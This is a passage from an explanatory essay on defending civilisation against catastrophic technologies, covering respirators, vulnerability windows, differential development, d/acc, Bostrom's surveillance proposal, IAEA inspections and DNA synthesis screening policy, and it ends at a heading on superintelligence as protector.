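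The essay's goal is for an ordinary group of people to convert a building within two weeks and reduce its contamination by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Someone who spent 16 hours a day in a building with a protection factor of 1,000, and eight hours outside in a respirator with a factor of 100, would have an overall factor of 250. Whether this would be enough depends on how many bacteria it takes to cause an infection, which is unknown because the organism doesn't exist. No one has shown that untrained people could do the conversion, and the essay calls for tests that might rule the idea out.

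Even a successful conversion would protect only the people inside. They would still need food, and neither respirators nor filtered homes would protect crops in open fields from a bacterium that could infect plants.

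## Does the defence arrive in time? Invention, cost and deployment

A good respirator protects against almost any airborne pathogen, but only for people who already have one. The vulnerability window is the time between a threat becoming usable and an adequate defence being in place. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay responding to Bostrom, argues that faster invention shortens this window. It assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, another technology that disarms it. Vaccines or protective equipment might protect people from a bioterrorist, and if anyone could make a nuclear bomb, people might live far apart in blast-resistant buildings.

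The essay makes one argument about the number of inventors and another about their speed. The first is that a threat and its antidote are more likely to arrive together if many people invent at once. The size of this effect depends on how much they invent at once. Suppose 100 technologies arrive in random order, and one is a threat and another its antidote. If they arrive one at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they arrive in batches of ten, the chance that it comes first or in the same batch is still only about 55 per cent.

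The argument about speed is better. Suppose a threat is 10 years away and its antidote is 40 years away. If people invent everything twice as fast, the threat arrives in 5 years and the antidote in 20, so the gap shrinks from 30 years to 15.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. Somebody may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while the protection may have to work everywhere all the time. The critic conceded that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and was unsure which consideration would matter more.

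The essayist answered that relative cost is what matters. A virus that costs an attacker five dollars per infection might call for a vaccine at one dollar a dose or a mask at 50 cents. The essayist wrote that the premise holds if "antidote" means a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the threat when both arrive together.

This definition assumes the point at issue, that an antidote protects people. Nobody can then call a technology an antidote without first showing that people could deploy it in time. The definition also makes the assumption that every threat has an antidote a much stronger claim. To support that assumption, the essay suggests that harmless technologies may outnumber civilisation-destroying ones by 500 million to one. But this ratio doesn't show that any of the harmless technologies would work against a particular threat.

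A low price does not guarantee fast deployment either. Eight billion doses at a dollar each would be cheap for the world, but factories making 500 million a month would need 16 months to produce them. Deployment can be slow even for an old invention such as the respirator. At the rate the United States bought respirators in 2023 and 2024, equipping 40 million critical workers would take about 30 years. If each respirator lasted ten years in storage, the stockpile would never exceed about 13.5 million.

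### What a longer window costs

Let *h* be the yearly risk of catastrophe while a window is open, and *T* the number of years it stays open. The chance of getting through is approximately

*e*<sup>−*hT*</sup>.

| Yearly risk | 5-year window | 10-year window | 30-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 95% | 86% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 22% |

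If a threat has a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year until a defence is in place, deploying the defence after ten years instead of 30 raises the chance of survival from 55 to 82 per cent. If the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, deploying it 20 years earlier raises the chance by only two percentage points. Speed therefore matters most against threats that somebody is likely to use soon.

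The risk will rarely stay constant. It may rise as more people learn to use the dangerous technology and fall as the defence spreads. When it changes, the sum of the yearly risks replaces *hT*. If people deploy a defence over ten years and the risk falls steadily from 2 per cent to zero, the total is 0.1, the same as five years at 2 per cent. But some defences do little until most people have them, as in the earlier example of an outbreak that shrank only once coverage passed 75 per cent.

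Several threats in succession are much more dangerous than one. The chance of getting through all of them is

*e*<sup>−(*h*<sub>1</sub>*T*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>*T*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub>*T*<sub>3</sub> + …)</sup>.

At a risk of 2 per cent a year, civilisation has about a 17 per cent chance of surviving three 30-year windows without a defence. The chance is 55 per cent for three ten-year windows and 14 per cent for ten of them. If such threats keep coming forever, the chance of surviving them all is zero unless the windows shrink or the risks fall, however short each window is. If the first window lasted ten years at 2 per cent a year and each later window contributed half as much risk as the one before, the annual risks would never add up to more than 0.4, and civilisation would have about a 67 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

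Faster invention also brings the next threat forward. Suppose a new threat appears every 20 years, and each exposes civilisation to a 2 per cent annual risk of destruction for ten years. Civilisation is then exposed for 50 years in each century and has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the century. If people invent everything twice as fast, threats appear every ten years and each lasts five, so the exposure per century is the same. Faster invention therefore makes people safer in the long run only if the number of threats is finite. If there are only five, doubling the speed cuts the total exposure from 50 years to 25 and raises the chance of surviving them all from 37 to 61 per cent.

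### Does faster science favour the defender?

New technologies are usually expensive and require rare skills, so large organisations tend to get them first. Most people do not want to commit mass murder, so the groups that do are usually small. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) argues from these two facts that faster science can help the defender.

In Clancy's model, the number of technological capabilities grows by a proportion *g* each year. A share *s* of them are defensive and a share *o* offensive. Large organisations can use a new capability at once, while small groups have to wait *T* years, where *T* now stands for this delay. If only small groups attack, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

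(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

The ratio rises with the growth rate *g*, even if science produces many more offensive capabilities than defensive ones. With a 20-year delay, the second factor is 1.81 when capabilities grow by 3 per cent a year and 2.19 when they grow by 4 per cent.

The result depends on the delay staying the same when science speeds up. If capabilities grew by 6 per cent a year but small groups caught up in ten years instead of 20, the factor would be 1.79, slightly below the 1.81 for 3 per cent growth and a 20-year delay. Clancy also considers whether artificial intelligence could give small groups early access to some of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for. If they got half of them at once, the factor at 3 per cent growth would fall from 1.81 to 1.29. The model leaves out attacks by states, and it counts defensive capabilities whether or not people have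 deployed them.

Clancy's own figures suggest the benefit would be small. The report mainly concerns a "time of perils" that starts when biotechnology lets small groups create much deadlier viruses. Bringing that period forward by a year raises the risk of extinction, unless better science also lowers the yearly risk by about 2 per cent of its level. As a rough guide to how much a year of science might lower that risk, Clancy uses its effect on ordinary mortality, which it reduces by about 0.26 per cent.

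Faster science could still reduce the total risk if it ended the dangerous period sooner, and Clancy gives some evidence that research shifts quickly towards new threats. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received large budget increases in response to AIDS in the 1980s and to fears of bioterrorism in the 2000s. After May 2020, about 5 per cent of new scientific papers concerned COVID-19, a disease unknown a year earlier. But these are mostly responses to dangers that people had already seen, and there would be no time to respond in this way to a technology that devastates civilisation the first time somebody uses it.

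Clancy also draws on a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated long-term risks. Their forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1 per cent of humanity will rise and then fall. The specialists' figure rises from 0.18 per cent before 2030 to 0.41 per cent in the following two decades, then falls to 0.13 per cent. The superforecasters' figures for the same periods are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 per cent. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity, and nobody knows how much of the fall they attributed to protective technology.

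Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6 per cent. This is the product of a 25 per cent chance that the specialists are right about the danger, a 50 per cent chance that slowing science could delay it, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science would not bring safety sooner. Clancy acknowledges that even a 6 per cent chance could determine the decision if the loss were large enough, but distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. Clancy therefore recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate aims.

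### Growth that raises risk and then lowers it

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general case for speed. They distinguish state risks from transition risks. People face a state risk, such as the danger that someone uses an existing arsenal, for each year they spend at a given level of technology. A transition risk, such as the danger that the first run of an unprecedented experiment goes wrong, comes from introducing a new technology.

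Suppose there are only state risks, and the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology *A*. The total risk *X* is δ(*A*) added up over time, and the chance of survival is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level, so *X* halves. If *X* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, the chance of survival rises from 55 to 74 per cent. The yearly risk may rise in the short run, because people reach dangerous levels sooner. This argument does not require the future to be safe, but if *X* is infinite, halving it leaves it infinite, and catastrophe comes eventually at any speed.

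Transition risks can reverse the result if hurrying makes each new technology more dangerous. Suppose a stretch of development carries a total state risk of 0.6 and a transition risk of 0.15 at normal speed, and the transition risk grows in proportion to speed. The two risks add up to 0.75, which gives a 47 per cent chance of survival. At double speed the state risk falls to 0.3 and the transition risk rises to 0.3, so the chance of survival rises to 55 per cent. At four times normal speed the chance falls back to 47 per cent, and at eight times it falls to 28 per cent.

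In the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the speed that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They pointed out that much of the earlier work had treated stopping as perfectly safe, which it isn't if a dangerous technology already exists.

Their second reason for speed is wealth. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should be willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk could then rise with growth and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some economists think pollution follows the same pattern.

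Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model has one sector that produces consumption goods, *C*, and another that produces safety goods, *H*. The yearly risk is proportional to

*C*<sup>ε</sup>/*H*<sup>β</sup>,

where ε and β measure how strongly each affects it. If ε is twice β, people must produce four times as many safety goods whenever consumption doubles, just to hold the risk constant. Under the best possible policy, risk falls towards zero if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough and ε is not much larger than β. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that if growth raises risk strongly and research brings rapidly diminishing returns, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the later version replaces safety goods with the share of output that people give up to reduce risk, and notes that a lack of coordination could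 prevent the fall.

Rivalry is one cause of such a failure. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of the model, observed that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Greater wealth would then pay for more weapons as well as more safety.

Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the coming peak is very high. Whether it is better depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose people can stay where they are at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or go through 30 years at 2 per cent a year and be safe afterwards. Over the next century, the annual risks add up to 10 per cent for staying and 60 per cent for going ahead. The totals are equal after 600 years, and from then on going ahead is safer, provided the later period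 is in fact safe.

### Does the dangerous period end?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that the defence will arrive in time. People who think existential risk is high usually blame the unprecedented destructive power of new technologies. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects a large and lasting fall in risk has to explain what would cause it.

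Thorstad calculates how the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how far the risk then falls. He supposes that the risk is 20 per cent per century during that period, and that some action reduces this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1 per cent per century, the action is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the risk drops only to 1 per cent, the action is worth 1.6 centuries. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the action is worth less than half a century even if the risk later drops to 0.1 per cent. The very large estimates of what protection is worth to future generations therefore require the danger to pass quickly and almost completely.

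Thorstad then examines the causes others have proposed. One is greater wisdom, but its advocates say little about why humanity would become wiser or how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. For example, if greater unity made a country with 5 per cent of the world's people care about all of them, its reasons to act might grow 20-fold, which Thorstad thinks is far short of the change required. He also doubts that settling other planets would soon protect people from engineered diseases. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could end the danger.

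Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a lasting fall in risk, but he has two main objections to it. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, but the danger of bioterrorism grows with knowledge of biology, whatever people consume. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, and there are good reasons to expect them to spend too little.

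The later work partly answers the first objection, because the argument about state risks makes the danger depend directly on technology. Clancy's evidence that scientists respond to new threats partly answers the second. But neither shows that the risk will become tiny. The specialists' forecast for engineered pandemics implies that the risk will fall by nearly 70 per cent from its peak, while in Thorstad's 16-century example the total risk must fall by 99.5 per cent. His argument shows only that the end of the danger is an assumption, not that the danger will last. Even if further dangers follow, a defence can be well worth having for people alive today.

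### Who pays for protection

Protection is often a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they helped pay for it. Someone who buys a respirator also protects the people they would have infected, who pay nothing towards it. A company that develops a broad vaccine may sell few doses before an outbreak and face pressure to sell them cheaply during one. Private buyers and sellers therefore tend to provide less protection than would be worth paying for if everyone's benefit were counted.

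Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a defence costs $10 billion and reduces the world's expected losses by $100 billion. A country that bears 5 per cent of those losses gains $5 billion, so it would lose money by paying the full cost itself, even though the world would gain ten times that cost. Each government would prefer another to pay. Thorstad adds that much of the benefit goes to future generations, who cannot vote, and that short election cycles favour quick results.

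The problem is less severe for cheap research, because a single funder can pay for it. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that a protective project can go ahead even if most funders misjudge it. If ten funders each have a 30 per cent chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to dangerous projects. If ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 40 per cent. Deploying a defence to billions of people still needs far more money than a single charitable funder is likely to have.

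### Changing the order of invention

Faster progress in general brings both threats and defences sooner. Differential technological development aims to make defences arrive before the threats. Bostrom used the term in a 2002 paper on existential risks, although Sandberg credits the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book. With molecular nanotechnology, for instance, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build the weapons.

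Order can matter even if people eventually invent everything that is possible. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines preceded long sea voyages, and suggests that this would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He describes three ways a technology can make another less dangerous:

- A safety technology changes the dangerous one. For example, coded locks on nuclear weapons make unauthorised use harder.
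- A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is but reduces the harm, as seat belts do in a car crash.
- A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. Replacements for the chemicals that destroyed ozone did this.

A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, gives a rough idea of how far money can change the order. Suppose the resources available for research grow at a steady rate *G*, and doubling the effort on a technology doubles its rate of progress. If a technology would normally take *t* years, and somebody multiplies its share of research by *k*, the new time *t*′ satisfies

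*e*<sup>*Gt*′</sup> − 1 = (*e*<sup>*Gt*</sup> − 1)/*k*.

If a threat and a defence are both 20 years away and research resources grow by 5 per cent a year, halving the threat's share of research delays it to about 30 years from now, and doubling the defence's share brings it forward to about 12. The defence then arrives about 17 years before the threat. But halving a technology's share can never delay it by more than the time total resources take to double, about 14 years here, because half of a doubled budget is as large as the original.

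Slowing a technology in practice is often harder than cutting its funding in a formula. Sandberg finds that bans work best when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body can decide on the ban and enforce it. Bans tend to fail against technologies that people can develop cheaply in small laboratories, including much of the biotechnology that worries Clancy. Sandberg therefore emphasises speeding up protection.

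Early buyers and research funders paid for improvements that later made solar panels cheap for everyone. The price of panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings reduce it by almost 90 per cent. Respirators or air filters might become cheaper in the same way, but only if somebody buys enough of them before a disaster.

#### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

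Inventors and officials have badly misjudged how inventions would affect war. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing a stealth bomber.

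Government restrictions may also slow the wrong people. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of enriching uranium with lasers, which could make both reactor fuel and weapons material more cheaply. A ban would stop companies that obey the law but might have little effect on a government determined to build a bomb. If regulators cannot separate dangerous research from related protective research, they may delay a defence as much as the threat.

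The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone to separate them for long. Clancy quotes his estimate that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps five years. Even a five-year delay could be valuable, because it would shorten a 30-year window to 25 years if the defence still arrived on its original date. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, that would raise the chance of survival from 55 to 61 per cent.

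Sandberg accepts that prediction is often unreliable, but thinks it is easier in some cases. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be extraordinarily destructive before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction also works better when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. He expects differential development to work best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem and has few indirect effects. A filter fits this description much better than a general advance in biology. Some proposals will still be impossible to classify, and a funder who insists on a direct effect will miss useful discoveries that nobody could have foreseen.

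#### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He favoured technologies that make defence easier than attack, in areas such as public health and computer security, especially those that people can use without relying on a central authority. He argued that people who can defend themselves have less need for a powerful state to protect them. This would avoid some of the policing that Bostrom thought a vulnerable world might require.

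Developing defences faster does not guarantee that they arrive before the threat. In his 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin accepted that slowing a dangerous technology might also be necessary. For advanced AI he suggested legal liability and, if that was not enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. He also discussed ways to fund defensive work as a public good, since much of it would not pay for itself.

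#### What people have built so far

Some protective technologies have received serious funding before the danger arrived. Sandberg mentions Safe Genes, an American military research programme to control and reverse gene editing, and work on better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening acts on an early step in making a pathogen, but an attacker can order from a supplier that does not screen.

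Encryption designed to resist quantum computers is the clearest example of people foreseeing a danger and preparing for it. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects communications. In August 2024, before anyone was known to have such a machine, the American standards agency NIST published its first three finished standards for quantum-resistant encryption. But the threat falls far short of devastating civilisation, and the defence is unusually easy to distribute because it is mostly software.

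Even so, organisations have to find and replace the old encryption in a vast number of devices. In 2022 the American government set 2035 as its target for removing most of the risk from its own systems. An enemy can also record messages now and decrypt them once a suitable quantum computer exists. If messages have to stay secret for 20 years and such a computer is 15 years away, their senders needed to start using the new encryption five years ago.

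## Does the defence bring a danger of its own? Surveillance as a general protection

Vaccines, respirators and interceptors all protect people after somebody has attacked. Surveillance could stop attackers while they are still preparing, so it might work even against a weapon that has no antidote. It could also give a government more power over people than any government has ever had.

Suppose an invention let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with materials that anyone can get. Bostrom argues that civilisation would need to monitor everyone in the world in real time to have a general capacity to deal with such inventions. He does not claim that every dangerous technology calls for this. Critics sometimes answer that good vaccines or masks would also stop an engineered pandemic. If they would, the pathogen is not the kind of invention he means, because he defines that kind as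 making devastation extremely likely unless policing or governance changes. The critics are then denying that such inventions will appear, not that they would require surveillance.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates the idea with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after a prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a tag around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Bostrom gives it a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". Computers classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches and listens, and can ask the wearer to explain or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation.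 The system also monitors its own officers.

He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person per year. That is about 1.1 trillion dollars a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes. But the 140 dollars is an assumed future price, not an estimate for a system that anyone has designed.

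He does not endorse building it. His argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance, and he says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh that reason.

### What it would have to notice

Surveillance is the right kind of defence because it acts between the decision to attack and the attack. Bostrom says how well it would work depends on how long the weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from lawful activity. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the materials are in every home. A biologist making a dangerous pathogen might spend most days doing the same things as one making a vaccine.

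Mass murderers are also very rare, so even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an attack whatever the punishment. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose that over a year the system flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It then flags 7,920 dangerous people and about eight million harmless ones. Only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags would be dangerous, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of people correctly.

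| Share of harmless people flagged in a year | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | about 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | about 10 |

Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The third row has that ratio, which would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. To stay within that limit while judging each person once a day, the system could make only about one false accusation in 3.7 million judgements. The real ratio would probably be worse, because not everyone willing to attack is preparing to in a given year.

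False alarms matter less if they lead only to a closer look. Eight million alerts a year is about 22,000 a day, and a few thousand officers could spend an hour on each one. But this helps only if an hour is enough to tell a plotter from an innocent person who owns the same equipment.

The system would also miss 80 of the 8,000 dangerous people. If each of them destroyed a city, 80 cities would be lost, and a single person able to start a pandemic would be enough to cause a catastrophe. For a 90 per cent chance of catching all 8,000, the system could have no more than about a one in 76,000 chance of missing each person. Flagging people on weaker evidence would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms.

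### States, accidents and timing

Monitoring individuals would protect much less against governments that are themselves the threat. Bostrom thinks it could even make war between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. It might help countries verify arms treaties, but he considers the opposite effect equally plausible. He therefore pairs surveillance with global governance strong enough to stop states from using such weapons. The same authority would have to make every state monitor its own people, because a pandemic that kills billions could start in a single unmonitored country.

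Accidents are another gap. If everyone involved believes an experiment is safe, an officer watching them has no reason to intervene. So although surveillance could work against many weapons that individuals might use, it does not cover every way a technology could devastate civilisation.

Bostrom also expects that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. There might be only a week's warning if a laboratory published a result and a blogger then explained how anyone could use it for mass destruction, so the system would have to exist already. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. He acknowledges that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", which people would have to accept before they knew whether the threat was real.

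### A state that can watch everyone

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a global surveillance state might increase the risk of catastrophe. A government can prevent attacks only while it holds power, so it would treat threats to its power as threats to everyone. It would have reasons to suppress dissent and to block inventions that might strengthen its opponents, including protective ones. It would also want highly destructive weapons of its own to deter revolts. And rulers who could prevent a catastrophe might not choose to, since a small group in control of the state might benefit even if a great many other people died.

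This worry is reasonable, because governments have killed millions of their own citizens with much cruder tools. Unlike those governments, a world government would have no foreign rivals, and its victims could not escape abroad, as some could before. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured such a government, it might never let people try an alternative.

The choice depends on how likely each disaster is. Let *v* be the probability that civilisation will be devastated without surveillance, and suppose surveillance would prevent this 80 per cent of the time. Let *d* be the probability that surveillance leads to permanent oppression, and suppose this is just as bad as devastation. Surveillance then reduces the overall danger only if *d* is less than about 0.8*v*. If *v* is 10 per cent, for example, *d* has to be below about 8 per cent, but nobody has a reliable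 estimate of either probability.

One reply to the objection is that people could stop the monitoring if the dangerous period ends. They would need a reliable way to take power back from officials who can see anyone trying to organise against them. Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in a calm period could reduce the risk of tyranny, because it might take the place of a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He admits, though, that even a well-run system might inspire others without the same democratic safeguards.

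Another reply is to limit who can see what. Under what Bostrom calls structured transparency, the system would run only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also imagines sending a suspicious recording, without names, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. These measures would make it hard for one corrupt official to misuse the system, but would protect less against a faction that controlled all the independent parties or could rewrite the rules.

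#### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's proposal and suspects there are alternatives. But he asks whether people could design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those they have now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they apply and strong practical safeguards elsewhere, because he thinks a mathematical proof cannot cover the whole of any real-world system.

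He is hopeful partly because, to his surprise, technology companies and the American National Security Agency seem to him to have done relatively little harm to individuals, even though Apple, for example, knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. He doesn't recommend the companies or the agency as a model. Another reason for hope is that designers have hardly tried some of the obvious ways of preventing abuse. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives.

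Safe surveillance is still a research question rather than a worked-out design. A proof can show that an encrypted message stays unreadable without a key, but no proof can ensure that the people who hold the keys will behave well for a century. The restraint of today's companies is also weak evidence that keyholders would behave well, since companies cannot imprison anyone and their customers can leave. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

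### Watching materials instead of people

Bostrom suggests several narrower measures that would be easier to start with. Governments could track dangerous materials, check the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, and allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA. He warns that such measures cover only some threats and may work only for a time. But they carry much less danger of oppression, because a record of uranium shipments reveals little about anyone's private life. The same is true of testing sewage for new pathogens.

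#### Nuclear safeguards

The oldest large system of this kind is the inspection of civil nuclear programmes by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) describes its main parts: accounting for nuclear material, examining plant designs, and visiting sites to check what governments have declared. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states. That averages about 40 people in the field each day, far fewer than it would take to watch eight billion people.

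The system depends on governments letting inspectors in. In June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Israel and the United States then attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Inspectors have since been able to visit the power station at Bushehr, but not the other main sites. Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks began, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

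Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the UN's nuclear agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Libnanews points out that this is a gap in the inspectors' knowledge, not evidence of diversion. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) says that on 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister refused access to the damaged sites until the war that began in February had definitively ended.

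The inspections gave other governments a precise account of Iran's uranium before the attacks. Inspectors could not keep track of it once Iran refused access, and they have no power to seize anything. A worldwide version of Bostrom's system would face a similar problem with any state strong enough to refuse surveillance.

#### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers often buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders for danger. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that his company and others compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many companies follow a common protocol voluntarily, but screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. Gammack also warns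 that artificial intelligence can help people design sequences unlike any in the databases.

On 5 November 2026 the American government turned part of this voluntary practice into a requirement. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that a federal standards agency has tested. Laboratory machines must not run jobs that the software has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

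The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals that receive no federal money. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by companies that make synthetic genes, and the House has a similar bill.

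*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports the reactions of several American researchers to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that it leaves out older machines already in laboratories, and that there are other ways to modify pathogens. She considered screening necessary but also wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals.

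Screening may spread beyond the United States without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt it to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing similar measures. Even if screening is widely adopted, the number of attacks it prevents will be hard to measure, because an attacker who gives up or goes elsewhere may leave no trace.

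### When people disagree about what protects

Surveillance is not the only technology that some people consider protective and others dangerous. In his 2024 notes, Nielsen reports that people often think the answer is obvious, but disagree about what it is. He gives several examples:

- Brain-computer interfaces connect a person's brain to a machine. Some people think they could help humans keep up with very capable AI. But a company or government might also use them to influence or dominate the people who have them.
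- Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by putting particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might limit the harm from global warming. It might also disrupt the Indian monsoon, on which the food supply of a large part of the world's population depends, and Bostrom warns against any form that would let one person drastically change the climate.
- Vaccines protect the people who receive them, but a government could withhold them from an enemy. One that had secretly vaccinated its own population could also release a disease at less risk to itself.

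Some of these examples are more uncertain than others. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall, and the dangers he describes arise only if somebody restricts vaccines or combines them with a weapon. Geoengineering could do great harm even if everyone involved meant well, and a missile shield could do so even if nobody ever used it.

### Judging the net effect

Whether a protective technology makes people safer overall depends largely on who controls it, what else it enables, and how rivals respond. A respirator does well on all three counts. Its wearer controls it, it has few harmful uses, and a country that stockpiles respirators gives its neighbours little reason to be afraid. A worldwide monitoring network does badly, because a few officials would control it and could retrain software that recognises bomb-making to recognise people planning a protest. Foreign governments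 might respond by building their own networks with fewer safeguards.

A monitoring network can pass unchanged from one government to the next. If each new government has a 2 per cent chance of misusing the network, and a new one takes office every five years, the chance that at least one misuses it within a century is about 33 per cent. A designer who trusts the present government should therefore ask what a much worse one could do with the network, and how easily people could dismantle it.

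Whether a protective technology creates a danger also depends on how people deploy it. A vaccine available to every country gives an attacker little advantage, but a secret stockpile of the same vaccine might look like preparation for biological war. DNA screening is safer if companies keep only the records they need and outsiders can check how officials use them. Because these conditions change, Nielsen wants people with different backgrounds to reassess protective technologies regularly and independently. The new American policy on DNA screening calls for a review at least every four years, but it doesn't cover most of the technologies on his list, and many of their funders don't have to review them.

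## Advanced AI as a defence against other technologies

People often propose advanced AI as a general defence because intelligence is useful against many kinds of threat. People need it to design a vaccine, run an air defence or negotiate a treaty, whereas a missile shield works only against missiles and a respirator only against things people breathe in. The boldest proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in almost every kind of thinking.

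### The case for a superintelligent protector

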